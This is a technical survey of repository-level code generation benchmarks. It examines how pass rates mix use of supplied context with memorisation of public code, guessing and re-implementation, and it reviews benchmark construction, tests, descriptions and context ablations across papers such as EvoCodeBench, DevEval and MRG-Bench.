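# Repository-level code generation benchmarks: supplied context or memorised knowledge

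## The task and the ways a model can pass it

Repository-level code generation is the task of writing a function that works inside an existing software project. Researchers build benchmarks for it by removing functions from real projects. They give a language model a description of each function, usually with some of the project's other code, and run the model's version against tests. Older benchmarks used small self-contained exercises, but most working code relies on other code in the same project. A pass should mean that the model read and used that other code, but a model can also pass because the project was in its training data, because it already knew the public libraries the project uses, or because it guessed a name correctly. The score is the same in each case.

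### Repositories, functions and training data

A repository is the folder that holds a software project's code files, often hundreds of them, along with its tests, documentation and history of changes. Programmers divide the code into functions, named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result or carry out an action. A class groups functions with the data they work on. In Python, the language of most of these benchmarks, code in a function refers to other members of the same class with the prefix `self.`. A function's opening line, called its signature, gives its name and inputs. An API is the set of functions, classes and parameters that a library or module offers to other code. For example, a programmer can check whether a file exists with `os.path.exists(...)`, from the API of Python's standard library, without needing to look at how it works inside.

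In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026), as in most benchmarks, the model receives a function's signature and, optionally, a short description, and writes the body, drawing on code from anywhere in the repository. Benchmarks vary in how much of the repository they give the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *EvoCodeBench* that 500 real repositories averaged 1.1 million tokens (words or fragments of words). GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, could take in 128,000, so they supplied only the file around the missing function. Newer experiments give models access to more of the repository. In *ReCUBE* (2026), models such as GPT-5 rebuild a whole missing file, either with the full repository context in one prompt or as agents that explore the files with ordinary command-line tools.

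A language model learns to write code by predicting the next token of existing code, which comes largely from public repositories. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained OpenAI's early code model Codex on Python files from 54 million repositories on GitHub, the main hosting site. A trained model can reproduce passages from such files even though it cannot look them up. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote the 164 exercises in their benchmark, HumanEval, by hand, because GitHub already held solutions to so many existing problems. More than ten public repositories, for example, had answers to problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. A benchmark of functions from real public projects lacks this protection, since the developers' own solution is already online.

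### Dependencies, and a function that cleans a cache

A standalone function uses only the language's built-ins and public libraries. Any other function has dependencies, which are functions, classes or variables from its own repository that it uses. Li and colleagues analysed more than a million functions from those 500 repositories and found that 73% had such dependencies.

A dependency may be in the same class, elsewhere in the same file, or in another file, from which the programmer has to import it. An example of the first kind is a function in an email library that checks `self.folder_encode`, a setting of the object it is part of. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (Hai, Nguyen and Bui, 2024) introduces RepoExec, a benchmark that includes a task with both of the other kinds. The function `camel_case_to_snake`, which turns a name like `MyString` into `my_string`,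 uses a search pattern from its own file, `manipulation.py`, and a checking function, `is_camel_case`, from `validation.py`. A model given only `manipulation.py` has the search pattern, but little more of the checking function than its name in an import line.

What a missing dependency does to a model is easiest to see in a case from EvoCodeBench, a set of 275 functions from 25 Python repositories. The function `_cleanup_cache` has to delete the folders in which a program keeps temporary data, so that corrupted files from an earlier run cause no trouble, and then create the folders afresh. The description does not give the folders' location. Li and colleagues put the task to GPT-4 with and without the surrounding code. The two attempts began like this:

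```python
# Signature and description only
for cache_dir in self.cache_directories:
    if os.path.exists(cache_dir):

# With the code above the function in view
cache_data_dir = _get_cache_data_dir()
cache_chunks_dir = _get_cache_dir()
```

GPT-4 made up the field `self.cache_directories` in the first attempt, and the program failed. In the second attempt, the prompt included two functions from slightly earlier in the same file that return the locations of the cache folders. GPT-4 called both and passed. Because the prompt supplied these same-file dependencies, the case does not show that GPT-4 could have found them in another file.

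### What counts as a pass

A test suite is a collection of small programs that call a function with chosen inputs and check what happens. For `_cleanup_cache`, a test might put a junk file into each cache folder, call the function, and check that the folders are there and empty. The alternative, comparing the model's code with the developers' code as text, works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual overlap than correct ones.

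Tests can pass incorrect programs or fail correct ones. When Hai and colleagues added tests to RepoExec, pass rates fell by more than five percentage points, because some programs had passed only when edge cases went untested. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing projects, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, and others had tests that enforced details the task description never mentioned.

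The usual score is pass@k, the estimated probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any passes, but the result swings a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

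The denominator counts all the ways of picking k programs out of n, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. The symbol in front means an average over all problems in the benchmark. Suppose a model writes five programs for one function and two of them pass. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 for this function is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Using the success rate of 2/5 to compute 1 − (3/5)² gives 0.64, but this method is biased and gives results that are too low on average. For k = 1, the pass@k formula reduces to c/n, the share of programs that pass.

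A larger k also makes a model more likely to pass by luck. A model that cannot see the repository and tries a different name for the cache field in each of ten programs has ten chances to guess one that exists.

### Six routes to the same result

A model could produce a correct `_cleanup_cache` in at least six ways. The last column of the table shows whether each would also work on a repository that has never been public.

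| Route | What it would look like for `_cleanup_cache` | Open on private code? |
|---|---|---|
| Using supplied context | The model finds the two helpers in the prompt and calls them | Yes |
| Verbatim recall | The model reproduces the developers' own version from training | No |
| Repository familiarity | The model has no memory of this function, but knows from training that the project has a `_get_cache_dir` | No |
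| Knowledge of common public APIs | The model checks and deletes folders with Python's standard file functions | Yes, where the code uses public libraries |
| Guessing from naming conventions | The model invents a likely name, and the name happens to exist | Sometimes |
| Re-implementing a helper | The model works out the folder locations in new code and ignores the helpers | Yes |

Real solutions mix these sources. GPT-4's successful version used the helpers from the file and drew on general knowledge of Python for the call to `os.path.exists`. The version that failed had also used that knowledge correctly.

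The clearest cases of verbatim recall come from bug-fixing, where the model has to repair existing code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.2 the identifier and part of the one-line description of a task to fix a bug in the web framework Django. GPT-5.2 replied with the exact condition that Django's developers had added, in the right method. Another Django task shows repository familiarity instead. Its tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and placed it at roughly the right version of Django, knowledge that OpenAI traced to the release notes. The model still had to write the code, but it had information about the project's later development that it could not have got from the supplied files.

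Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, made a similar distinction on the same bug-fixing benchmark by grading what models could produce before they saw any repository file. For every model, more than 65% of tasks showed clear evidence of leaked knowledge, which could be as little as the names of the affected files or functions. More than 18% showed recall of the actual fix or its tests.

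Knowledge of public APIs is useful, but it goes out of date. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a RepoExec task in which a model had access to the repository but not to the external library that the function had to call. The model wrote the call from memory, used an argument that was incompatible with the installed version, and failed. When the prompt included the library's code, the model generated a compatible call and all tests passed.

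Li and colleagues were surprised that models given no context still called some of the right dependencies. They inspected these cases and found two explanations. Some dependencies can be inferred from the description, such as the function that sets up the object to be returned. Others have names that match their purpose, such as `send_request()`, and a model trained on millions of functions can often guess them. The invented `self.cache_directories` is a guess of this second kind. The name is sensible, and if the developers had chosen it, GPT-4 would have got that line right without seeing any of the project.

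Re-implementation produces working code that a reviewer might still reject. In one RepoExec task, the function `maybe_future` has to wrap a value in a "future", an object that represents a result still to come. The prompt included a helper, `_create_future`, which makes such an object and also removes superfluous entries from its debugging record. The two models whose answers Hai and colleagues print both built the object directly, skipped the clean-up, and passed every test. Re-implementation causes problems later, during maintenance. If a model copied the logic for finding the cache folders into `_cleanup_cache` and a developer then moved the cache, the function would keep cleaning the old location.

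### Why the pass rate cannot separate them

Tests check what a program does when it runs, and all six routes can produce programs that do the same thing. Two models that each solve 20 functions out of 100 get the same pass@1, even if one read the files and the other remembered the answers. Inspecting the code shows whether a solution uses the helpers directly, but a solution that does could come from reading or from memory, since the developers' version, recalled word for word, calls the same helpers.

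Comparing runs with and without context, as in the cache example, is more informative because only the prompt changes. The supplied file could still help the model recognise a project it had seen in training. That is unlikely for `_cleanup_cache`, because the benchmark's repositories date from October 2023 onwards, and a second paper titled *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives April 2023 as the end of GPT-4's training data.

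Which routes are fair depends on what the score is for. These benchmarks exist to measure how well a model uses supplied context. Knowledge of public APIs is also a real skill, so a score that includes it is a fair measure of general programming ability, but weak evidence that the model can read a repository. Re-implementation produces the right behaviour but doesn't show that the model can use the repository's existing code, which is what a repository-level test adds. Guessing is harder to classify. A good sense of likely names helps a programmer search, but a guess that wasn't checked against the files produced `self.cache_directories`. Verbatim recall invalidates the score. OpenAI compares it to showing students the questions and answers before an exam, and has stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason. Repository familiarity also undermines the score, though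 less severely, except for users who work on the repository in question, since a model that knows Django well is a better tool for someone who works on Django itself.

Most professional programmers work on code that belongs to an employer, with in-house helpers whose names appear nowhere in public. Unless that code is in a model's training set, recall and familiarity cannot help the model complete it. The benchmarks draw mostly on public projects, and Li and colleagues think that training data now contains almost all open-source repositories. A company that chooses a model by its benchmark score may therefore be paying for knowledge of public projects that does not help with its own code.

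An experiment by Chen, Yang and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect. They disguised the public repositories of SWE-bench Verified by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did, and they reworded the task descriptions. Pass@1 on the bug-fixing tasks fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same treatment did not change pass@1 on tasks newer than the models, which suggests that the disguise had removed familiar cues and had not simply made the work harder. A disguised public project still calls the same public libraries and does the same job as the original, but a company's internal system may resemble nothing in the training data, so the loss there could well be larger.

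## How the benchmarks are built and which tasks need other files

The group that made EvoCodeBench also made *DevEval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), one of the most widely used benchmarks for repository-level generation. They extracted 590,365 functions from 500 Python projects and found working tests for only 3,764, fewer than one in 150. Every benchmark of this kind requires similar filtering, because a task needs a description, tests that run and, usually, a record of the repository code that the developers' version uses. The filtering determines how much a pass means and how many tasks involve other files.

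### Repositories, functions and dependencies

DevEval's projects come from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Li and colleagues took 50 leading projects under each of ten popular topics. In *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) chose larger projects for their benchmark, REPOCOD. It has 980 tasks from 11 projects, each with at least 2,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users). REPOCOD's projects average 2,610 files, compared by their count with 164 in DevEval and 152 in CoderEval, an older benchmark with 230 Python tasks. Benchmark builders like popular projects because they tend to have good tests and documentation, but these are also the projects that a model has most likely seen in training.

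Li, Gao and Zhang (2025) built *MRG-Bench* from newer code. They started with 1,000 repositories in Python, Java and Go, all created after January 2023. Only 22 passed checks that the project ran and that its functions had comments and adequate tests. All 383 tasks come from those 22, so the conventions of a few projects can affect the score.

After choosing repositories, the builders use a parser to split the files into functions and discard trivial ones. For REPOCOD, Liang and colleagues also kept only functions whose docstring, the description at the top of a function, was longer than ten lines. That rule favours long, carefully documented functions. The developers' solutions in REPOCOD average 332 tokens, compared with 86 in DevEval and 108 in CoderEval, and GPT-4o passed fewer than 10% of the tasks with solutions longer than 232 tokens. The length of the solutions may therefore explain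 much of a low score on REPOCOD.

Benchmark builders mostly find a function's dependencies through static analysis, which examines code without running it. A tool lists the names in the function's body and traces each one to its definition. For RepoExec, Hai and colleagues drop names that are only inputs or type labels, and they include only the code that the function uses directly. For DevEval, 13 developers labelled the dependencies by hand. They recorded a full path such as `A.py::ClassB::close`, because a repository can hold several functions named `close`. CoderEval lists only the bare name, which does not distinguish between them. Static analysis can miss dependencies in Python, because some calls resolve to a particular function only when the program runs.

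In the last step, the builders set the proportion of standalone tasks to match the source projects. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *DevEval* by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), reports that 26.2% of functions in the 500 source projects were standalone. After annotation, 862 standalone functions and 1,984 functions with dependencies remained. The builders kept all 1,984 and drew 706 of the standalone functions at random to reproduce the 26.2% share. The later version is smaller, with 1,874 tasks according to its paper and 1,825 in the released data, but its builders aimed for the same proportions.

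### Where the tests come from

Most benchmark builders reuse the developers' own tests and must work out which tests exercise which function. Li, Gao and Zhang link each test to the functions that it calls. Liang and colleagues also run the tests and trace every function that executes, which catches indirect calls. They then use a cruder but more reliable method, replacing the target function with a deliberate error, running the whole suite again, and keeping each test that used to pass and now fails. This cuts the average number of tests per task from nearly 18,000 to 314, and the running time from 217 hours to 23.

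Liang and colleagues count an average of 2.1 tests per task in DevEval's released data. The earlier DevEval paper reports 7.95, perhaps because it counts separate cases within one test function. On either count, a wrong solution is more likely to pass DevEval's tests than REPOCOD's, although many of REPOCOD's 314 tests per task may check much the same thing.

Reusing developers' tests also excludes every function they never tested. Hai and colleagues avoid this by having models write the tests for RepoExec. CodeLlama-13b drafts assertions, which state that a given input must produce a given output. If the real function returns a different output, a script replaces the expected output with the real one. GPT-3.5 then adds tests for unusual inputs. They drop a task if its tests run less than 40% of the function's lines, and the average is 96%.

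This procedure treats the developers' code as correct. If that code has a bug, or returns a list in an order that the description doesn't specify, a sensible alternative fails. High test coverage doesn't prevent this, because coverage shows only that a line ran, not that a test checked its effect. The same limit applies to MRG-Bench, which includes only functions whose tests run every line.

Tests can also stop working. In *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the developers' own solutions through DevEval's tests, and 209 of 1,825 failed. DevEval's builders had kept only functions whose solutions passed, so something changed between the builders' setup and the later one. Liu and colleagues point to the lack of a sandbox, a software environment that is the same for every user. They count all 209 tasks as failures for every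 method, so the highest possible score is 88.5%.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) abandoned pass rates in *In Line with Context* because the tests were unstable. Their scores on DevEval and RepoExec varied considerably from run to run, and the same generated code often failed for reasons unrelated to the model. They instead compared the text of the generated code with the developers' version, despite the known weakness of that method. Li, Gao and Zhang distribute MRG-Bench with a ready-made container, which packages the projects with the software they need and should prevent most failures of this kind.

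### What the descriptions give away

Too little detail in a description makes it unclear what the developers wanted, while too much gives the model part of the solution.

The developers who wrote DevEval's descriptions spent about 674 hours on them. The descriptions average 91.5 tokens, compared with 41.5 in CoderEval. According to the earlier paper, the benchmark's builders encouraged the developers to include a rough process for solving the problem. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions for EvoCodeBench. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4's descriptions of 50 functions with human ones, and the judges rated 41 pairs as ties, preferred GPT-4's description in five and preferred the human one in four. GPT-4's descriptions cost $0.54 and the human ones $31.25. The judges rated completeness and clarity, but a description that gives away the implementation can do well on both.

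In the `_cleanup_cache` task, for example, the description gives the function's whole procedure except the location of the folders. This isn't all bad for a test of context use, because the model still has to find the two helpers, which the description doesn't name. It would be a bigger problem in a task where the logic is the hard part, because a model could pass by translating the description into Python. GPT-4 also wrote the descriptions it was tested on, and it may find its own phrasing easy to follow.

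Li, Gao and Zhang object that model-written descriptions do not resemble what programmers write, and they use the developers' own comments. They back this up with a measurement. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Let B be the comments on 10,000 functions from popular projects, and A the descriptions in a benchmark. They compute

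$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\min_{a \in A}\lVert a-b\rVert_2$$

which is the average distance from a real comment to the nearest description in the benchmark. MRG-Bench's error was close to that of a random sample of real comments, and EvoCodeBench's was clearly higher. Machine writing may not be the only cause, since EvoCodeBench's descriptions also follow a fixed format and come from different projects.

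Real comments have the opposite fault of saying too little. Li, Gao and Zhang had five models vote on why Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed MRG-Bench tasks. The models attributed more than 68% of the failures to missing information about what the function should do, rather than how to do it. Li and colleagues reviewed 50 of GPT-4's failures on EvoCodeBench by hand and attributed only one to a vague description. The two studies used different models and judges, and a fuller view of the repository might have supplied some of the missing information in MRG-Bench. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that terse comments cause many of the MRG-Bench failures.

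### How CrossCodeEval selected its examples

DevEval, EvoCodeBench and REPOCOD all report scores for models that saw no other files, but none of them used such runs to remove tasks. *CROSSCODEEVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did, and it took more care than these later benchmarks to choose examples that depend on another file. Like RepoBench, also from 2023, it asks a model to complete a single line or statement and scores the answer by its similarity to the original, without tests.

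Their method breaks the program on purpose. In one example, a file imports the class `CaseConverter` from elsewhere in the project and calls its method `camel_to_snake`. A script replaces the import with an empty class of the same name:

```python
class CaseConverter:    # replaces the import
    pass

CaseConverter.camel_to_snake(...)    # error: no such member
```

Pylint, a program that checks Python code without running it, now reports that `CaseConverter` has no member `camel_to_snake`. The definition must be in the other file, so the benchmark uses the line as an example. The model receives the file up to a random point on that line, before the method's name, and must finish the statement.

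Looking for missing members is also useful because the import line in the prompt contains the name of the class but not the names of its methods. In RepoExec's `camel_case_to_snake` task, by contrast, the import line already contains the name of the function the model needs, `is_camel_case`.

Ding and colleagues then remove examples that are too easy. If a file uses the same method several times, they keep only the first use, because a model could copy the later ones from it. They also drop examples whose answer appears word for word in another file of the repository. Finally, they give StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model, each prompt without any other file and delete every example it completes exactly. This last filter removes fewer than 10% of the examples, which the model evidently completed by guesswork or memory.

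How well the filter works depends on the model it uses, which here was StarCoderBase-1B. After filtering, that model could complete only 0.19% of the Python examples from the current file. The 3-billion-parameter version completed 4.8%, and the largest StarCoder model, with 15.5 billion parameters, completed 8.8%. Larger models guess better or remember more, and the scores do not distinguish the two. Human checkers, who had no training data to remember, judged 2% of a sample of 100 Python examples predictable from the current file and another 9.5% possibly so. Anyone reusing the method today would need a much stronger model as the filter.

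### How many tasks need other files

Liang and colleagues sorted the tasks of three benchmarks on the same scale, according to where the developers' solution finds its dependencies.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standalone | Same file only | Other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval (Python) | 230 | 36.5% | 53.5% | 10.0% |
| DevEval | 1,825 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 31.3% |
| REPOCOD | 980 | 31.1% | 18.1% | 50.8% |

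RepoExec has cross-file dependencies in 22.8% of its 355 tasks, or about 81, a share between those of CoderEval and DevEval. CoderEval's share is 10%, or 23 tasks, so one lucky guess raises the pass rate on its cross-file tasks by more than four percentage points. Every task in MRG-Bench calls another function in the repository, but that function may be in the same file.

The mix of task types has a large effect on the overall score. On REPOCOD, with similar functions from the repository in the prompt, GPT-4o passed 44.6% of the standalone tasks, 36.7% of the same-file tasks and 12.9% of the cross-file tasks, for 27.0% overall. With CoderEval's mix of tasks, the same three pass rates would give an overall score of 37.2%.

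These counts depend heavily on definitions, as DevEval shows. Hu and colleagues divided its tasks by the calls between functions. In 62.3% of the tasks, the target function neither calls another function in the repository nor is called by one. In another 16.4% it is only called by others, in 15.3% it only calls others, and in 6.0% both are true. Yet DevEval's builders class only 27% of its tasks as standalone.

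Li and colleagues count any function, class or variable from the repository as a dependency, while Hu and colleagues use a call graph, a map of which functions call which. A method that reads the setting `self.folder_encode` and uses nothing else from the project therefore has a dependency by Li and colleagues' definition but no link in Hu and colleagues' call graph. The same is true of a function whose only dependency is a constant, such as a search pattern.

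Li and colleagues ignore callers, which complicates the comparison. A function that uses only Python's built-ins is standalone in DevEval even if other functions call it, but Hu and colleagues would place it in the callers-only group. The fair comparison is therefore with all the tasks that lack callees, which make up 78.7%. If 78.7% of tasks call no repository function and 73% depend on the repository in some way, at least half of all tasks must be in both groups. Those tasks have dependencies that the call graph leaves out. Many of these must be settings, constants and the like, but others may be real calls that the analysis missed, since static tools have trouble with Python.

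Neither figure gives the share of tasks that need other files. The 62.3% group can include functions that are impossible to write without seeing the rest of the class, and the 73% includes many functions whose dependencies are all in the same file. The 31.3% that Liang and colleagues report comes closest, but it describes the developers' solutions. A model may instead re-implement the helper or copy a call from elsewhere in the same file. Li and colleagues saw GPT-4 copy calls this way on EvoCodeBench, though the copied calls could have arguments that did not fit. The share of DevEval tasks that require another file is therefore probably below 31%.

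### Current scores on DevEval and CoderEval

Liu and colleagues report scores from 2026 on both benchmarks for their own method, DyCoder. A model picks a few promising functions from the repository, follows the calls they make for up to ten steps, and keeps the five it rates as most relevant. The prompt also includes the ten functions whose embeddings are closest to that of the target's signature and description. The table gives pass@1.

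| Model | CoderEval | DevEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 51.04% | 47.25% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 49.48% | 46.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.35% | 28.39% |

RepoScope, the strongest rival method in the paper's comparison, reached 43.22% and 45.39% with DeepSeek-v3.2. None of the three models was among the strongest available when the paper appeared, so a frontier model would probably do better.

DeepSeek-v3.2 passed about 862 of DevEval's 1,825 tasks, or 47%, whereas GPT-4 Turbo reached 53.04% in 2024. Excluding the 209 tasks that nobody could pass in the DeepSeek test environment, because their reference solutions failed there, raises DeepSeek's score to 53.4% of 1,616, which is enough to close the gap. The set-ups also differ. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code above and below the missing function in its file, while Liu and colleagues supplied selected functions.

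The total scores also don't show whether the models can use other files. A model that failed every cross-file task could still score 90% on CoderEval and about 69% on DevEval, or somewhat less on DevEval if the 209 tasks count as failures. All the 2026 scores in the table are well below those limits.

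## Scores with and without repository context

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. Here, they give a model the same tasks, vary only the repository context in the prompt, and compare the pass rates. Without context, the model sees only the target function's signature and description. Other runs add the rest of the function's file, the functions that the developers' solution calls, snippets that a search tool retrieves from the repository, or as much of the repository as fits in the prompt.

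A model that scores well without repository context must already know or guess a good deal. If its score rises sharply when context is added, it is probably using that context. Both inferences are reasonable, but each has exceptions large enough to change how a score should be interpreted.

### GPT-4's 57 passes on EvoCodeBench

Li and colleagues ran ten models on EvoCodeBench's 275 tasks. GPT-4 passed 7.27% of the tasks without context, 17.45% with the code above the missing function in its file, and 20.73% with the code both above and below it. For these scores, GPT-4 wrote one program per task, so the percentages correspond to 20, 48 and 57 tasks.

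Suppose that GPT-4 passed the same 20 tasks again once it had context. Then 20 of its 57 passes, or 35%, could have come without any context, and the other 37 appeared only when it could see the file. For the run with only the code above, the share is 20 out of 48, or 42%. In general, if $p_0$ is the pass rate without context and $p_c$ the rate with it,

$$\text{share of passes also achieved without context} \le \frac{p_0}{p_c}$$

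The true overlap is smaller if the extra code led GPT-4 to fail some of the 20 tasks it passed without context. But a single attempt understates what a model can do without context. With ten attempts per task, GPT-4's score rises to 11.49% (about 32 tasks) without context and 25.34% (about 70) with code on both sides, so the overlap is at most 45% of the tasks it passes with context.

The ten models passed between 11 and 20 tasks from the signature and description alone, and between 15 and 48 when they were also given the code above. Most of the difference between strong and weak models on this benchmark therefore appears only with context. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 with 7 billion parameters, went from 11 passes to 15, so nearly three quarters of its passes could have come without context.

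None of these prompts included other files. Li and colleagues reviewed 50 GPT-4 failures on prompts that included the code before and after the part to be generated. Faulty logic caused 29 of them, and missing context, such as APIs defined elsewhere in the repository, caused 20. If that sample is typical, missing context caused about 87 of the 218 failures.

In a separate test, EvoCodeBench replaced the local file with five functions from the repository whose names resembled the target's. GPT-4's score rose from 8.31% without context to 12.29%, a smaller gain than the local file gave. The no-context score was about one percentage point higher than in the main experiment, although the condition should have been the same, so differences of two or three tasks on this benchmark mean little.

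### Why the local file helps more than the called functions

MRG-Bench is a stricter test, because every task calls another function in the repository. GPT-4o passed 6.4% of the tasks without context and 28.9% with the local file, cut to 6,000 tokens where necessary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8.6% to 32.5%. These scores are averages over Python, Java and Go.

Li, Gao and Zhang tried more kinds of context on DeepSeek-Coder-33B, the best open model in their tests. The table gives its pass@1.

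| Context in the prompt | Python | Java | Go | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 6.4% |
| Signatures of called functions | 13.3% | 7.6% | 5.1% | 8.7% |
| Full code of called functions | 19.6% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 12.8% |
| Snippets from an embedding search | 17.1% | 11.3% | 10.2% | 12.9% |
| Snippets from RepoCoder | 15.8% | 20.8% | 17.7% | 18.1% |
| Local file | 25.5% | 21.5% | 19.6% | 22.2% |

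RepoCoder is a retrieval method in which the model drafts code, searches the repository for similar code, and tries again.

Li, Gao and Zhang took the called functions from the developers' own solution, so the prompt identified exactly which repository functions to use. A programmer starting on the task would not have that information. Surprisingly, these functions' signatures made no difference in Go and their full code added only about two percentage points, while the local file added 14. In Python, the exception, the called functions' code gave about two thirds of the gain that the local file gave.

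This is partly because the two kinds of context overlap. A called function is often in the same file, so the file supplies some of the code in the list and much else. The list also contains only functions, so it leaves out constants, class definitions and the fields of an object.

Results from *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* support this explanation. The paper presents Hydra, a retrieval method that predicts a function's dependencies and adds similar code as examples. On DevEval, a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters passed 17.27% of tasks with Hydra. Its score fell to 14.76% when the search excluded functions, 14.15% when it excluded classes, and 15.72% when it excluded variables. A prompt that contains only functions therefore leaves out classes and variables, which matter about as much.

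The file also shows what the function is for. Five models judged Claude's MRG-Bench failures and attributed most of them to a lack of such information. Li, Gao and Zhang kept only the verdicts on which at least four of the five models agreed, which was 86.3% of cases. Neighbouring functions can supply some of this information, and the local file reduced such failures in Java and Go, but hardly at all in Python. The verdicts alone are weak evidence because Claude was one of the judges of its own failures. Adding the missing information and rerunning the tasks would be a stronger test.

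Hu and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of the context from their own method on DevEval. The generated code's textual similarity to the developers' version fell from 70.50% to 65.12% without the functions that call the target, and to 65.87% without the functions that the target calls. These scores don't measure whether the code passes tests. Callers contain nothing that the new function needs to call, but they show which inputs it will receive and what it must return.

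These results suggest that the local-file gain doesn't come only from finding the right helper and calling it. Some of the gain comes from the model knowing what to write, and some could come from code that the benchmark should have hidden. DeepSeek-Coder's average score doubled when it received the full code of the called functions, so the results don't show that models ignore those functions.

Adding context beyond the local file did not help much. When Li, Gao and Zhang gave Claude all the code in the target's folder, up to 100,000 tokens, it averaged 33.1%, compared with 32.5% for the file alone. Given just the file, models trained to reason at length did slightly better, at 35.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 35.1% for o3-mini.

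### When retrieved code makes the score worse

A retrieval tool estimates which code is relevant, so an ablation with retrieved snippets measures both the tool and the model. With GPT-4.1 mini, Hydra raised pass@1 from 21.58% to 43.55% on RepoExec and from 19.72% to 31.91% on DevEval. RepoCoder hardly changed the RepoExec score and lowered the DevEval score to 17.48%.

*MRCoder* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) varied the number of context snippets. On CoderEval, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passed 25.2% of tasks with no snippets, 31.3% with three and 23.9% with ten, slightly worse than with none. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B peaked at 37.0% with five and fell to 33.5% with ten.

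The ten snippets contained useful code. In Wang and colleagues' method, a smaller model writes drafts, and the system keeps only snippets that share API calls with a draft or closely resemble it. With the same ten snippets filtered this way, DeepSeek-Coder passed 36.5% of the tasks. A flat or falling score can therefore mean that irrelevant code offset or outweighed the benefit of the relevant code.

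Retrieving many more of the right dependencies can raise the score only slightly. On RepoExec, Hydra's dependency predictor found 92% of the dependencies used in the developers' solutions, while a search based on shared words found 54%. Yet the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 21.97% of tasks with the predictor and 20.79% with the word search. This agrees with the MRG-Bench result that called functions are only part of what a model needs. Both methods also returned mostly irrelevant code, which may have hidden some of the benefit of finding more dependencies.

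Even the no-context score depends on the set-up. The same Qwen model passed 7.10% of DevEval tasks in the Hydra experiments and 13.0% in those of Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues excluded 363 tasks whose reference solutions failed in their environment, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the model still passed more tasks in their experiments (190 of 1,462) than in the Hydra experiments (about 130 of 1,825). Prompts, sampling and test environments probably account for the rest. A no-context score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a score with context from another.

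### GPT-5.4 and a paired comparison

In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on 2,324 functions in five programming languages. GPT-5.4 passed 48.8% from a structured prompt with no retrieved code, and 71.7% with code retrieved by RepoCoder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40.4% to 58.7%, and DeepSeek-V4 Pro from 50.7% to 65.9%.

The starting scores are far above those on EvoCodeBench or MRG-Bench. Better models are one possible reason, but there are others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see the developers' code when it wrote the task descriptions, and the prompts also described inputs, outputs and interfaces. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the public repositories in training.

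In Java and C++, most of the improvement came from more of the code compiling. The share of GPT-5.4's Java functions that compiled rose from 45.3% to 76.5%, and the pass rate rose by almost the same amount, from 33.3% to 65.4%. A compiler rejects names and types that don't exist, so this suggests that the retrieved code corrected wrong guesses about the repository.

In Python, GPT-5.4 scored 42.5% without retrieval and 42.1% with RepoCoder. Another retrieval method, AlignCoder, cut its score to 19.8%. The other two models improved in Python with RepoCoder, so the tasks alone don't explain GPT-5.4's flat result. GPT-5.4 might have memorised these Python projects, or RepoCoder might have retrieved little that the model could use, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

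Yang and colleagues also had the models write the same 1,891 functions in two ways, either alone or as part of the whole file. For the whole-file version, they extracted each function and tested it in the original repository. Writing the whole file raised GPT-5.4's pass rate from 50.1% to 55.0% and Claude's from 40.2% to 51.6%.

They attribute the gain to related implementations in the same file. But the task removes the function bodies from the file and leaves a skeleton. When a model generates the file directly, it sees the other functions' signatures and descriptions, and any code it has already written for them. The comparison is therefore better evidence that describing the surrounding code helps than that models use existing code well.

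The paired results also test the assumption behind the EvoCodeBench count, that context does not turn passes into failures. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose result changed. GPT-5.4's net gain was about 93 tasks, with a p-value of 0.0005. These two figures imply that about 700 results changed, roughly 400 from fail to pass and 300 from pass to fail. If the published p-value already includes a correction for multiple tests, fewer results changed from pass to fail, but still more than 200.

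Some of these losses are due to chance, because the models' output varies between runs. Writing a whole file is also harder than writing one function. Even so, many individual results can change in both directions without showing in the totals. The 35% for EvoCodeBench is best read as an upper limit on the overlap between two particular runs.

### Rebuilding a whole file in ReCUBE

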